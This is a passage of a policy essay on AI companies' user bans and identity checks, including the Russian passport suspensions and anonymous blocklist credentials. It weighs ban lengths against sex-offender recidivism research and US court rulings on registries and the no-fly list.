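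Anthropic has given two descriptions of who is asked to verify their identity. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said the checks apply to a small subset of users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and give those users a way to appeal. Anthropic describes a wider group on its help page, where it says users may be asked when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. The July 2026 privacy policy is broad enough to fit either description. It applies only to the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

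The identity check has some merit as a way to avoid a ban. A flagged user can keep the account by becoming traceable, which someone planning a crime may not want. But the check confirms only who the user is, not what they intend. The father who photographed his son for the doctor would have passed easily, and someone planning a shooting under their own name might pass too.

Users also have to trust another company with their documents and facial measurements, and a face, unlike a password, cannot be replaced after a leak. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* notes that Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and then dropped it after users objected. In a separate incident, about 2,500 files connected with Persona turned up on an accessible government-authorised server, though it is unclear how sensitive they were.

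Anthropic's promises about verification data would make it hard to use its identity checks for a cross-provider ban. It promises to use the data only to confirm who users are and to meet its legal and safety obligations. It also says the data stays between the user, Persona and Anthropic unless the law requires disclosure. Anthropic could not send a banned user's passport details to OpenAI without breaking or rewriting that promise.

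Persona could in principle recognise the same person at Anthropic and OpenAI, since both have used it. Its contract with Anthropic limits it to providing verification and improving its ability to prevent fraud. It isn't clear whether the second purpose would allow Persona to warn one client about a user banned by another, and there is no evidence that it does so. But a shared supplier could lead to cross-provider bans without the AI companies agreeing on a list.

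### The Russian passport suspensions

In October 2026, people with Russian passports began reporting that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they verified their identity. One was a subscriber living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Anthropic had taken his payment two days earlier. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. A user in Georgia published a letter, apparently from Anthropic, that mentioned "a large number of signals" of policy violations but didn't identify any of them.

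Anthropic had not commented on these complaints when Meduza published its article. Its rules exclude people who are physically in unsupported countries such as Russia and China, companies registered there and their employees anywhere in the world, and companies controlled by owners in those countries. The rules don't mention citizenship. When Russian media reported them as a new ban in November, Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the list of supported countries had not changed since May.

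The cause of the suspensions is therefore uncertain. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused them. Some holders of Chinese passports passed the check even though China is also unsupported, which counts against a simple rule based on the passport's country. Anthropic may have treated a Russian passport, together with other data, as a sign that someone was in Russia or worked for a Russian company. Meduza reports that bans affected people abroad who had no residence permit outside Russia, which would fit this explanation. But a passport shows citizenship, not residence, so this method would produce mistakes, particularly among emigrants. The reports also come from affected users who chose to post, and users who passed with a Russian passport had less reason to do so.

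The numbers circulating are no more reliable. Antipov quotes an estimate from MWS AI that about 90% of active Claude accounts belonging to users in Russia had faced some restriction by the end of November, and that fewer than 5% of those asked to verify had succeeded. MWS AI, which sells its own AI product, based the estimate on industry contacts, social media posts and surveys of paying users. Most of the people counted were breaking Anthropic's location rule, so a low pass rate among them would mean the checks worked, at least at first. A grey market in verification has since grown up alongside the one in accounts.

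The main problem these bans pose for a shared list is that they had nothing to do with misuse. A company that collects passports to catch dangerous people can also use them to enforce any of its other rules, including commercial and geopolitical ones. If Anthropic's bans had passed automatically to its competitors, an engineer in New Zealand could have lost access to every competitor's chatbot as well.

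### Approving people for risky capabilities

OpenAI also verifies some of its users. In April 2025, it began asking organisations that use its API to verify themselves with a government-issued document before using some of its more advanced models. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for one person to verify many accounts. ChatGPT estimates whether users are adults, and adults it wrongly treats as minors can correct this through Persona.

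Identity checks can also widen access, as in Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched in February 2026. Defending a network and attacking one involve many of the same techniques, so a model that refuses every suspicious request also refuses security professionals. Under the programme, individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply for their teams, and OpenAI then lets them do security work that its safeguards might otherwise restrict.

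A ban system lets everyone use everything until the company catches them misusing it, while an approval scheme withholds a few risky capabilities until someone gives a reason to be trusted with them. The difference matters most when a banned user opens a new account. After an ordinary ban, the new account restores everything they lost. Under an approval scheme, they regain only the capabilities open to everyone and have to earn approval again for the rest.

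Approval also reduces the problem that misusers are rare, because the company has to screen only those who apply. If only 100,000 people apply for a risky capability, it can examine each of them properly, and anyone it wrongly turns away can still use the chatbot. The company can also withdraw approval, as OpenAI did in August 2026, without necessarily closing the account. Like Sweden's tighter identity checks on cheques, approval restricts the opportunity for misuse.

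Requiring approval burdens legitimate users who are hard to vouch for. An independent researcher in a country with poor identity documents may know more about security than an employee of a large bank, but will find it harder to prove. Approved accounts also become worth stealing. Approval works only for capabilities that a company can separate from the rest. Talking about violence or writing a flattering message to a lonely stranger requires no special permission, so approval would do little about would-be killers or romance scams.

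### Blocking a person without naming them

So far, a more reliable ban has meant giving the company more personal information. Cryptographers have shown that this isn't strictly necessary. Tsang, Au and colleagues (2007), in *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials*, designed a system in which a service can block someone without ever learning who they are. It works in four steps:

1. A registration authority checks that a person has not enrolled before. The person's device then receives a credential tied to a secret number, x, which the authority never learns.
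2. At each login, the device produces a fresh number, b, and a tag, t = bˣ, calculated in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work backwards from b and t to x.
3. If the person misuses the service during that session, the company adds b and t to its blocklist.
4. At every later login, the device must prove that its credential is valid and that its own x would not have produced any tag on the list.

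The last step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a user prove to the company that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose a user's secret, x, is 7, and the tag for each session is the remainder when bˣ is divided by 23. In a session with b = 3, the tag is 2, because 3⁷ = 2,187, which is 2 more than a multiple of 23. In another session with b = 4, the tag is 8. The company can't see that 2 and 8 came from the same person. But if it blocks the first session, this user can't get through, because they would have to prove that 3ˣ doesn't give 2, and for x = 7 it does. Someone whose secret is 5 gets 13 and passes. With numbers this small, anyone could try every possible x, so real systems use enormous ones.

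The design has several advantages over an ordinary blocklist. Users can see whether they are on the list before they log in. After a successful appeal, the company deletes one entry and the person can return. A second company could check the first company's tags as well as its own, so the two could enforce a cross-provider ban without exchanging names or email addresses.

Its most obvious weakness is speed, because at every login the device must prove something about every entry on the list. Assuming each entry takes a thousandth of a second, a list of 1,000 serious cases would add one second, and a list of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in half a year would add more than three hours. Tsang and colleagues later designed a faster system, *PEREA* (2008), in which the company's computing work doesn't grow with the length of the list, but the company must catch misuse before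 the person has logged in a certain number of further times.

A deeper problem is that the company can't connect one session with another, so it would miss misuse that becomes visible only over weeks, including model copying and many scams. It would also have no name to give the police. If it read a credible plan for a shooting, it could only block the writer, unless the conversation revealed who they were.

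*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a less strict form of anonymity, mainly to address the difficulty of telling people from AI-run accounts. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person one credential. The person uses it to show a service that they are a real person, and receives a pseudonym that works only there. They get the same pseudonym each time they return, so the service can follow their behaviour over time and ban them permanently without knowing their name. Neither the issuer nor other services can link the person's pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

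Because of that last protection, a ban at one company can't be applied to the same person at another. Personhood credentials would have made it much harder for Van Rootselaar to open a second ChatGPT account, but they would not have kept her off Claude. Companies could agree to count as a single service, so that each person had one pseudonym for all of them. But they could then also combine everything that person did with every chatbot, which the design is meant to prevent.

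Both systems depend on how well the issuer limits each person to one credential. Adler and colleagues expect several issuers, so that no single one has too much power over who counts as a person online. But someone with credentials from three issuers can sign up three times with any service that accepts all three. Issuers also have to replace lost credentials without letting banned users escape their bans, and provide credentials to people who have no identity documents.

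Neither system stops people from lending, selling or losing control of a credential. Locking the credential to a phone or a face makes this harder, but a trafficked scam worker's boss could still force them to log in, and the worker could not get another credential after a ban.

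## How long an exclusion should last

The length of a ban matters more as companies get better at recognising banned people, because a ban tied to a face or passport could keep someone out for decades.

US states list sex offenders for ten years to life. Alabama, Florida and South Carolina list all of theirs for life, according to Logan's *Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, and most states offer very little chance of leaving early. Researchers who followed offenders for up to 25 years found that most did not stay dangerous for decades, which weakens the case for such long periods.

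### How risk falls with time

Hanson, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *High-Risk Sex Offenders May Not Be High Risk Forever*, pooled 21 samples totalling 7,740 sexual offenders and calculated how many reoffended in each year of a 20-year follow-up. They grouped people by their score on the Static-99R, a ten-item risk scale. In the high-risk group, 22% had a new recorded sexual offence within five years of release. Among those in the group who had gone ten years without one, the rate over the next five years was 4.2%. The low-risk group's rate stayed between 1% and 5% throughout.

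In *Declaration of R. Karl Hanson*, Hanson (2023) told a federal court in Michigan that the risk fell, on average, by about half for every five years people spent in the community without a new sexual offence. He was a paid expert for registrants challenging the state's law. The table applies this rate of decline to 100 people who start with a five-year risk of 20%.

| Years since release | Still offence-free | Risk over the next five years | Expected to reoffend in that time |
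|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| 10 | 72 | 5% | 3.6 |
| 15 | 68.4 | 2.5% | 1.7 |

About 33 of the 100 reoffend within 20 years, and 20 of them do so in the first five.

A listing becomes pointless before the risk reaches zero, because people with convictions for other crimes also sometimes commit a first sexual offence, and no state registers them in advance. Hanson and his co-authors estimated their risk at 1% to 2% over five years, using 11 studies covering 543,204 such people. In the example, where a 20% risk halves every five years, it falls to 2% after 5 × log₂(20 ÷ 2), or about 16.6 years. In 2018, Hanson, Harris and three others estimated how long people at each Static-99R risk level take to fall below 2%.

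| Risk level at release | Offence-free years needed |
|---|---|
| Very low | 0 |
| Below average | 3–6 |
| Average | 8–13 |
| Above average | 16–18 |
| Well above average | 21 or more |

The evidence for the last row is thin. The researchers could follow only 394 people beyond 20 offence-free years, and one of them reoffended. That is statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 1.4%, which is still below the threshold. But high-risk people made up only 15% of the original sample, and many had already reoffended, so probably fewer than 60 of the 394 had started out high-risk. The data therefore support Hanson's claim that after 20 years all offenders are no more dangerous than other men, but the support is stronger for typical offenders than for high-risk ones.

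Part of the decline may occur without any change in anyone's character. If a group contains a few people who will soon offend again and many who never will, those who remain offence-free become a safer group as the police catch the repeat offenders. Ageing presumably explains some of the decline too, since nearly every kind of offending becomes rarer with age.

Michigan's records show the same pattern. Hanson, Marquez Alcala and Prescott (2025), in *How Public Registries Obscure Sexual Recidivism Risk*, analysed data on all 45,145 people on the state's registry. The rate of new sexual convictions was 4.9% in the first five years after release, 2.2% in the next five, and just under 2% in years 10 to 15. The researchers estimate that between 16,574 and 19,994 of the roughly 35,000 registrants living in the community were no more likely to commit a sexual offence than the average man. This estimate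 relies on risk scores from other places, because Michigan had scored only some of its registrants. The researchers were experts for the plaintiffs, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their analysis. Even if the true number is half their estimate, the registry includes thousands of people who pose no more risk than the average man. Of the registrants in the community, 70% are listed for life.

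Most AI misuse has little in common with sexual offending, so the figures for other crimes may be a better guide. Hanson cites Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura's study of 88,000 people first arrested in New York in 1980. After 7.7 years without another arrest, those arrested for robbery at 18 were no more likely to be arrested than other people their age. The figure was 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 3.8 years for burglary.

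### Offences that nobody detects

The main objection to these findings is that the rates count only offences that reached the police or the courts, and most sexual offences don't. Scurich and John (2025), in *Relative Impact of Underreporting and Desistance on the Dark Figure*, simulated how much reoffending the records might miss. They assumed that risk falls by 12.3% a year, which is close to halving every five years, and varied the share of offences that lead to a charge from 100% to 5%. Their estimate of true reoffending rose as that share fell, and it rose more steeply at lower shares. They also found that a faster decline in risk makes reoffending happen earlier but hardly changes the total over 25 years.

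A shorter listing would give up the later years of coverage. If more of the reoffending happens early, less of it happens in those years, so the finding about timing is less of a problem for shorter listings than it sounds.

Hanson and colleagues reply that undetected offences affect the comparison groups too. Suppose courts convict only a quarter of the people who offend. A recorded rate of 2% then means a true rate of 8%, both for former sex offenders and for people with other convictions. The researchers add that police are, if anything, more likely to catch someone with a record. This is a good argument against treating the two groups differently. It doesn't settle whether 8% is an acceptable risk, and it would fail if people learned from a first conviction how to avoid a second.

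*The Problem with Assumptions*, a response to an earlier simulation by Scurich and John, argues that their high estimates followed directly from their assumptions and from unrepresentative studies. The newer simulation drops one of those assumptions, that risk stays constant over time. But no simulation can show how many offences go undetected.

### What long listing costs registrants and their families

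*The Effect of Megan's Law on Sex Offender Reintegration* (2005) reports a survey of 183 men in outpatient treatment in Florida. About a third had experienced serious consequences, such as job loss, loss of a home, threats, harassment or property damage. Physical assault was relatively rare. Most described effects such as stress, isolation and shame, though some also saw benefits, including motivation. According to *Collateral Consequences of Sex Offender Registration* (2014), other surveys typically found low to moderate stress, and a substantial number of registrants had lost a job when someone discovered their status.

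Registration also affects relatives. For *Collateral Damage*, Levenson and Tewksbury surveyed 584 family members online. The most pressing issue they named was the registrant's trouble finding work and the money problems that followed. Those who lived with the registrant were more likely to face threats and harassment from neighbours. More than half of the registrants' children had reportedly experienced problems such as teasing, depression or anxiety. Tewksbury and Levenson (2009) explain in *Stress Experiences of Family of Registered Sex Offenders* that the relatives were visitors to online support and advocacy groups. Families who are coping well have less reason to visit such groups, so the percentages are probably too high for registrants' families in general.

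Michigan's records don't have this problem because they cover every registrant. About 55% of registrants had a job, 3% of those in the community were homeless, and around 10% had been homeless at some point since registering. More than a quarter of the registrants in the community were 60 or older, so many of those without jobs may have retired.

These figures don't measure how much of the hardship the registry caused. People leaving prison struggle to find work and housing anyway, and the surveys had no comparison group of unregistered people with similar convictions.

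Critics make the plausible but unproven claim that these hardships lead to more offending, since unstable work and housing are known risk factors. The best support is Prescott and Rockoff's estimate that public exposure increases reoffending. The surveys add little because they measured hardship but didn't track reoffending. Recorded sexual reoffending has fallen over the past 20 years while registries were growing, but Hanson and colleagues point out that it also fell in Canada, which has never had a public registry, so the trend is weak evidence either way.

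But the case against very long listings doesn't depend on it. If a registrant's risk after 18 years is no higher than anyone else's, keeping him listed prevents almost nothing, and harms such as a lost job or a bullied child are reason enough to remove him from the registry.

### Why good conduct under a ban proves little

When Hanson and colleagues calculated reoffending rates in Michigan, they subtracted the time people had spent in prison. Risk declines among people who could have offended and didn't, and prisoners have much less opportunity to offend. For the same reason, years spent under an effective AI ban shouldn't count as good conduct. Someone whom every AI company has refused for ten years had no chance to misuse their services. Among released offenders, the more dangerous people tend to reoffend, so those who haven't reoffended are a lower-risk group. Under an effective ban, the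 more dangerous people can't be distinguished this way, because nobody in the group has been able to misuse the services.

A permanent ban from every service prevents people from building the record of responsible use that could justify ending it. Someone who evades the ban and uses a second account responsibly for five years has good evidence of having changed, but cannot present it without admitting to the evasion.

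Companies would still have some evidence. A person who was 17 when a company banned them is likely to be less reckless at 27. A clean criminal record is also useful evidence about violence, but much less useful about fraud or harassment that the police never hear of. But nobody has published a reoffending curve for AI misuse like the one for sexual offences, and companies can't produce one while they keep out everyone they have banned.

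### How long other lists keep people

Several financial industry lists exclude people or businesses without requiring a conviction, and they keep entries for less time than US registries do. Cifas, a British non-profit through which banks and other firms share fraud records, keeps records of suspected fraud for up to six years and records of identity theft victims for 13 months. Mastercard's MATCH list, which banks consult before they let a business accept cards, keeps entries on merchants whose accounts a bank has terminated for five years. The Tech Coalition hasn't published how long Lantern keeps entries.

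Neither financial period appears to be based on research on reoffending. Defaults also stay on British credit files for six years, so Cifas may be following custom. Still, five or six years is close to the waiting periods governments set for ordinary crimes. According to Hanson and colleagues, people with adult convictions typically wait five to ten years before they can have their record sealed or receive a pardon. An AI company that wanted a standard ban length for serious but non-violent misuse could reasonably start with five years and shorten it if returning users behaved well.

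### Expiry, review or staged return

A fixed expiry date is the cheapest way to end a ban because it needs no staff. It also treats everyone alike and would work for the millions of accounts that companies ban each year. But it readmits dangerous users along with harmless ones, and it depends on accurate records. A 2025 audit of Michigan's registry estimated that the date of conviction was wrong in 4,671 of about 44,000 entries. Many of these errors were probably small, but with automatic expiry a mistyped year could keep someone out a decade too long. On a shared list, companies would also have to agree that copying another company's ban doesn't restart its term.

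Review on request takes the individual into account. Massachusetts lets registrants ask for a new risk classification after a set time or when they have new evidence, and Britain's Supreme Court has ruled that lifelong registration must allow for review. But a user banned by every AI company would have little new evidence to show a reviewer. Reviewers also have a reason to refuse, because they will be held responsible if they readmit someone who then hurts people, while nobody will notice if they turn away a harmless applicant. A company could partly correct for this by letting bans expire by default and requiring staff to justify each extension.

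Good evidence doesn't help if officials are allowed to ignore it. An Oregon court ruled in 2024 that the state had to assess registrants' present risk, which meant considering their years without an offence. In 2025 the legislature changed the law to let officials rely only on the risk at release.

Restoring access in stages would produce the missing evidence. A company could verify a banned user's identity and give them a basic chatbot without bulk access or the ability to run long tasks unattended. It would monitor the account closely and restore other features if nothing went wrong.

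Suppose that 20% of the people who come back are persistent misusers and the other 80% never break the rules again. Each year, the company catches 60% of the persistent misusers still on the service. After one year, they make up 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or 9%, of the users with a clean record. After two years they make up 4%, and after three years less than 2%. Under a complete ban, the share would still be 20%, because the company would have no new evidence of who is a persistent misuser.

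How well a staged return works depends on how much the company can detect. A patient scammer might behave for a year to get bulk access back, and good conduct on a limited service is weak evidence of how someone would use a more powerful one. Returning users would also have to accept that staff may read their conversations, a serious intrusion, especially for those banned by mistake. None of this works if the company can't recognise the same person under a new account. For ordinary misuse, the best arrangement is probably a fixed term with the option of an earlier, staged return. A company with too few staff for close monitoring could still offer the fixed term.

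### Rising costs and the case for permanent bans

A ban from every AI service harms people more as schools and employers come to expect them to use AI. Data on this is limited, but one rough indicator is how often banned users appeal. The share of Anthropic's bans that led to an appeal fell from 5% in the first half of 2025 to 3.5% a year later. This doesn't suggest growing dependence on Claude, though bans on bulk fake accounts may be pulling the share down. The banned users could also still turn to other chatbots, which a cross-provider ban would prevent.

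The right length for a ban depends on this cost and on the harm it prevents. Let r be the chance that a newly banned person would commit a serious misuse within a year, b the share of such misuse that the ban prevents, H the harm it would do, and C the cost to the person of a year without AI. If the risk halves every h years, the ban is worth keeping for

h × log₂(r × b × H ÷ C) years

The values in the table are invented, with h set at five years and $10 billion standing for about 1,000 deaths.

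| Case | r | b | H | C | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4% | 0.5 | $100,000 | $500 | 10 years |
| Fraud, when AI is needed for work | 4% | 0.5 | $100,000 | $1,000 | 5 years |
| Mass killing | 0.01% | 0.5 | $10 billion | $1,000 | 45 years |
| Mass killing, when the ban is easy to get around | 0.01% | 0.01 | $10 billion | $1,000 | 17 years |

Each doubling of the cost shortens the ban by the time it takes the risk to halve, here five years. If the risk halved every year, as it might for teenagers testing limits, the first ban would last two years. The formula leaves out deterrence, and r has to be an average over everyone on the list, including people who did nothing wrong.

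The third row supports permanent bans. When one misuse could kill a thousand people, even a one-in-10,000 chance of it justifies a ban for most of an adult's life. Companies also can't test whether it is safe to let such people return. Hanson could treat one reoffence among 394 people as reassuring, but the same result would not be reassuring if the offence were releasing a deadly virus.

The weakness of this argument is that no one knows r for mass killing, and with a large enough H, almost any guess produces a life ban. The result also depends heavily on b, as the fourth row shows. Someone determined to kill on that scale would probably try open-weight models or a borrowed account. If the ban stopped only one attempt in a hundred, the justified length would fall to 17 years.

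Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by making only a narrow part of the ban permanent. Hardly anyone needs a chatbot's help to grow a pathogen, so permanently withholding that help barely harms a banned person, even if the company was wrong about them. The person could eventually regain access to the rest of the service. A narrow restriction wouldn't stop someone planning a shooting, though, and in that case the company has to choose between a long ban and an account that its staff watch closely.

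## What courts have required of registries and watchlists

A mistaken exclusion does more harm when the person can't get it corrected. AI companies set their own appeal procedures, but courts have decided what governments owe the people they list. Those rulings don't bind private companies, whose duties come from other law, but they are useful here because judges had to work out which safeguards prevent mistakes and when a list can do without them.

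### What due process means

The US Constitution forbids governments to take away a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". This usually means that the government tells the person what it decided (notice) and why (reasons), lets the person respond, and has someone impartial consider the response. If a company emails a user that it has "disabled your account for violating our policies", the user gets notice but hardly any reasons, and so has to guess what to deny.

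How much process a person is due varies. US courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits, and weigh three things:

- what the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Judges' reasoning resembles a cost-benefit calculation, though they don't put numbers on the losses or burdens involved. The government owes a safeguard if the wrongful losses it would prevent outweigh the burden of providing it. Someone barred from flying is therefore owed stronger safeguards than someone searched twice at the airport, because being barred is a greater loss.

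### Registries that follow from a conviction

On 5 March 2003, the US Supreme Court decided two challenges to sex offender registries, and the states won both. One of them, *Smith v. Doe*, concerned two Alaskan men who had sexually abused children. Both had left prison in 1990 and completed treatment. Alaska passed its registry law in 1994 and applied it to them retroactively. They had to confirm their details every three months for life, and the state put most of its registry online, including photographs, addresses and employers. The Constitution forbids retroactive punishment, so the case depended on whether registration was punishment or regulation.

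The Court held by six votes to three that Alaska's law was regulation. The majority accepted that the legislature had meant to protect the public, not to punish anyone. The men therefore had to show by "the clearest proof" that the law's effects were harsh enough to amount to punishment anyway, and the majority found that they hadn't. In its view, the shame came from the conviction, which was already public, and the website only made an accurate record easier to find. Registrants could still move house and change jobs without permission. The majority considered the law's burdens milder than a ban on working in banking or practising medicine, which earlier courts had treated as regulation. It also allowed Alaska to treat convicted sex offenders as a class, without assessing how dangerous each one was.

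Later research has weakened some of the majority's evidence. The majority called the risk of reoffending "frightening and high", a phrase from an earlier case, but Zgoba and colleagues later found a recorded sexual reoffending rate of about 5% within five years in four states. The majority also defended long registration periods by citing research that some child molesters reoffend as late as 20 years after release. Hanson's later work suggests that, although some do reoffend that late, the average risk halves about every five years. Better figures might not have changed the result, because the Court required only a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose.

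In the second case, the US Supreme Court's *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003), a registrant argued that he wasn't dangerous and that Connecticut should have given him a hearing to prove it before publishing his details. The lower courts agreed and stopped the state from publishing its registry, but the Supreme Court reversed them without dissent. Connecticut listed people because a court had convicted them, and it said on its website that officials had not assessed whether anyone listed was currently dangerous. A hearing on dangerousness could not have changed the listing, so the Constitution didn't require one. Only the conviction mattered, and the man had already had "a procedurally safeguarded opportunity to contest" it. Justice Scalia compared him to a 15-year-old who wants a hearing to prove that he drives safely.

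The Court did not decide whether Connecticut's rule was fair in itself, because the registrant had challenged only the procedure. Justice Souter added that the state let some offenders, but not others, ask a judge for an exemption, a distinction that someone might challenge as unequal treatment.

Both rulings rely on the registrants having already been through a criminal case. Neither of the Alaskan men contested the charges at trial, but both could have. No court would have tested the accusation behind an AI ban, and because there would be no public conviction, the stigma of being on a shared list would come from the list itself.

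The Connecticut reasoning also shows a problem with a strict shared blocklist. If company B refuses everyone company A has banned, the only fact that matters at B is whether A banned the user. A hearing at B would be as pointless as the one the Connecticut registrant wanted, and the user's only protection would be whatever safeguards A applied before the ban. Under Lantern's rule, B has to find a violation of its own policies, so the user has something to contest there.

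### When added burdens became punishment

Michigan's registry began as a private police file under a 1994 law. By 2011, the state had put it online, sorted registrants into tiers, and barred most of them from living, working or loitering within 1,000 feet of a school. Registrants also had to report in person as soon as they changed cars or opened a new email account. Six registrants sued. One had never committed a sexual offence and was on the registry for a kidnapping during a 1990 robbery of a McDonald's. Another had pleaded guilty to having sex with his 14-year-old girlfriend when he was 18, under a law that would otherwise have kept his record sealed.

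In *Does v. Snyder* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit applied the test from the Alaska case and reached the opposite result. The judges thought Michigan's school zones resembled banishment and its in-person reporting resembled parole. The state also published each person's tier, which implied how dangerous they currently were, without assessing them or allowing an appeal. The registry therefore added to the shame of the conviction.

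The judges weighed these burdens against the law's benefits and found little evidence that it made anyone safer. Michigan had never analysed reoffending, although it had the data. The judges cited Prescott and Rockoff's study as showing that laws like Michigan's increase reoffending. But the study found this only for public notification, not for police registration, and Michigan had both. It therefore supports the court's doubts about the law's benefits better than the court's suggestion that the law did harm.

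The ruling stopped Michigan from applying the 2006 and 2011 additions to people who had offended before those additions took effect, but left the state free to apply them to later offenders. It binds courts only in Michigan, Ohio, Tennessee and Kentucky, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Snyder v. Does FAQ*. The highest courts of several states, including Alaska's in 2008, have reached similar conclusions about their own registries. Michigan's 2021 revision dropped the school zones but kept the tiers, and in September 2024 a federal judge held parts of it unconstitutional too.

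An AI ban list could grow in the same way. Suppose a company bans someone in 2026 and he doesn't appeal, because he can use a competitor's service. If the companies start sharing bans in 2028 and include old ones, he loses every service over an accusation he never thought worth contesting. The companies could avoid this by sharing only new bans, or by reopening appeals for people with old ones.

### A ban from social media

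North Carolina made it a felony for registered sex offenders to use social networks that they knew were open to children, which covered nearly all the popular ones. The state prosecuted more than 1,000 people under the law, including Lester Packingham, who had posted on Facebook about a good experience in traffic court.

In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), all eight US Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that a state law barring registered sex offenders from social media violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The state had a good reason to protect children, but the law kept registrants off sites where people follow the news, look for jobs and discuss politics. The Court said that people with convictions may especially need such sites if they are trying to reform. It assumed that a state could still pass narrower laws, such as bans on contacting a child or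 using a website to gather information about one.

Three justices agreed with the result but not with the sweeping language about the internet. Justice Alito called that language "undisciplined dicta", meaning loose remarks that the decision didn't need, and the three feared it would obstruct more careful restrictions, according to the UNC School of Government's *North Carolina's Commercial Social Networking Ban for Sex Offenders Is Unconstitutional*.

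The case concerned a criminal law and did not prevent social networks from removing registrants themselves, as Facebook and MySpace had done in New York. But a law ordering AI companies to refuse everyone on a list could face the same objection if courts came to see chatbots as similarly important sources of information. A law that only stopped listed people from generating sexual images would have a better chance of being upheld. Packingham won despite his conviction for a sex offence, so an equally broad ban on people with no conviction would presumably be even harder to defend.

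### The no-fly list

The US no-fly list is the closest government equivalent of an AI ban list, because officials can add people who haven't been convicted of a crime. A centre run by the FBI decides whom to include, and it needs only "reasonable suspicion" that someone poses a terrorist threat, a much lower standard than "more likely than not". Until 2015, travellers who couldn't board could complain to the Department of Homeland Security, which eventually sent a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list.

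Thirteen US citizens challenged this system before the US District Court for the District of Oregon in *Latif v. Holder* (2014). Ayman Latif, a former Marine, was stranded in Egypt with his family and missed the medical evaluations he needed to keep his veteran's disability benefits, which fell from $899 a month to nothing. Raymond Knaeble, an Army veteran, lost a job offer because he couldn't fly home from Colombia for a medical examination. He eventually spent 12 days travelling back through Central America and Mexico, where officials repeatedly detained and questioned him.

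Judge Anna Brown applied the *Mathews* test. The government argued that the plaintiffs had lost little because they could travel by other means. Brown found that most international journeys had no realistic alternative to flying, and that the Constitution protects people even if they have not lost every means of travel. The FBI centre also shared watchlist information with 22 foreign governments, so a listing could cause trouble on land and at sea as well. Similarly, the argument that a person banned from an AI service can go elsewhere is weaker when companies share bans.

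The risk of error was high because the government needed little evidence and the traveller couldn't see any of it. Brown cited the case of Rahinah Ibrahim, whom an official nominated to the list by mistake in 2004. The government soon removed her but didn't discover the mistake until 2013, and she was still having trouble with her records and visas in 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List*, other travellers have reportedly missed flights because their names resembled a listed person's. TransUnion's customers had the same problem with a different list. Appealing to a judge didn't solve this, because the judge asked only whether the record met the low standard. The judge also received whatever the traveller had submitted with his complaint, but the traveller had written it without knowing the allegations.

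Brown accepted that fighting terrorism and protecting secrets were compelling interests, but ruled that the government still had to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and give them reasons specific enough for them to respond to. It could provide unclassified summaries or show the secret evidence to a lawyer with security clearance. If it withheld both, it had to justify that decision case by case, subject to court review. Brown left the government to design the new procedure, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Latif v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

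The government later told the court that it had removed seven of the 13 plaintiffs from the list. If more than half of the plaintiffs didn't need to be on the list, the old complaint procedure was probably missing many similar cases, though the removals don't prove that the original listings were mistakes.

Under the new procedure, introduced in 2015, citizens on the list can learn that they are on it and which of four criteria they meet. They may also get a summary of the evidence. The same district court's *Opinion and Order* (2016) found that this met most of the requirements in principle. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), an opinion by Judge Raymond Fisher, an appeals court upheld the procedure for the four remaining plaintiffs. Three of them had received fairly detailed allegations, such as weapons training in Somalia. The fourth had received one sentence, mentioning "concerns about the nature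 and purpose" of his 2010 trip to Yemen. The judges had seen classified evidence about him and were satisfied. They did not decide whether the same procedure would be good enough for anyone other than these four men.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented the men, objects in *Kashem et al. v. Barr et al* (2019) that the government still keeps its full reasons secret, withholds evidence that might clear them, and refuses a live hearing where they could question witnesses. According to the ACLU, none of the four had ever been charged with a crime, and each had been unable to fly for more than nine years. The objection is most convincing for the man who was given the one-sentence explanation, because he could describe his trip but couldn't rebut a specific claim about whom he had met there. It is less convincing for the other three, who knew the main allegations and submitted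 no evidence to rebut them.

### Quiet removal from a list

Yonas Fikre, a US citizen from Portland, went to Sudan on business in 2009. He says that FBI agents told him there that he was on the no-fly list and offered to help him get off it if he informed on members of his mosque. He refused and then travelled to the United Arab Emirates, where he says the authorities detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He sued from Sweden. In 2016, the government took him off the list and asked the courts to dismiss the case, arguing that his removal had resolved it.

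In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously let Fikre's lawsuit over his placement on the No Fly List continue, even though the government had taken him off it. The government had promised not to relist him based on the information it then had, but it hadn't said why it had listed him. He might therefore be relisted for doing the same thing again, such as attending the same mosque. The government had warned that letting such cases proceed could force it to reveal classified information, according to The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case*. The Court did not decide whether the listing had been lawful, and Fikre's account remained untested.

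A company that restores a banned account without explanation leaves the user in a similar position. A novelist who gets her account back after two weeks doesn't know whether to avoid murder scenes, and the company may not have corrected the classifier that flagged her.

### Hearing people before exclusion, and again later

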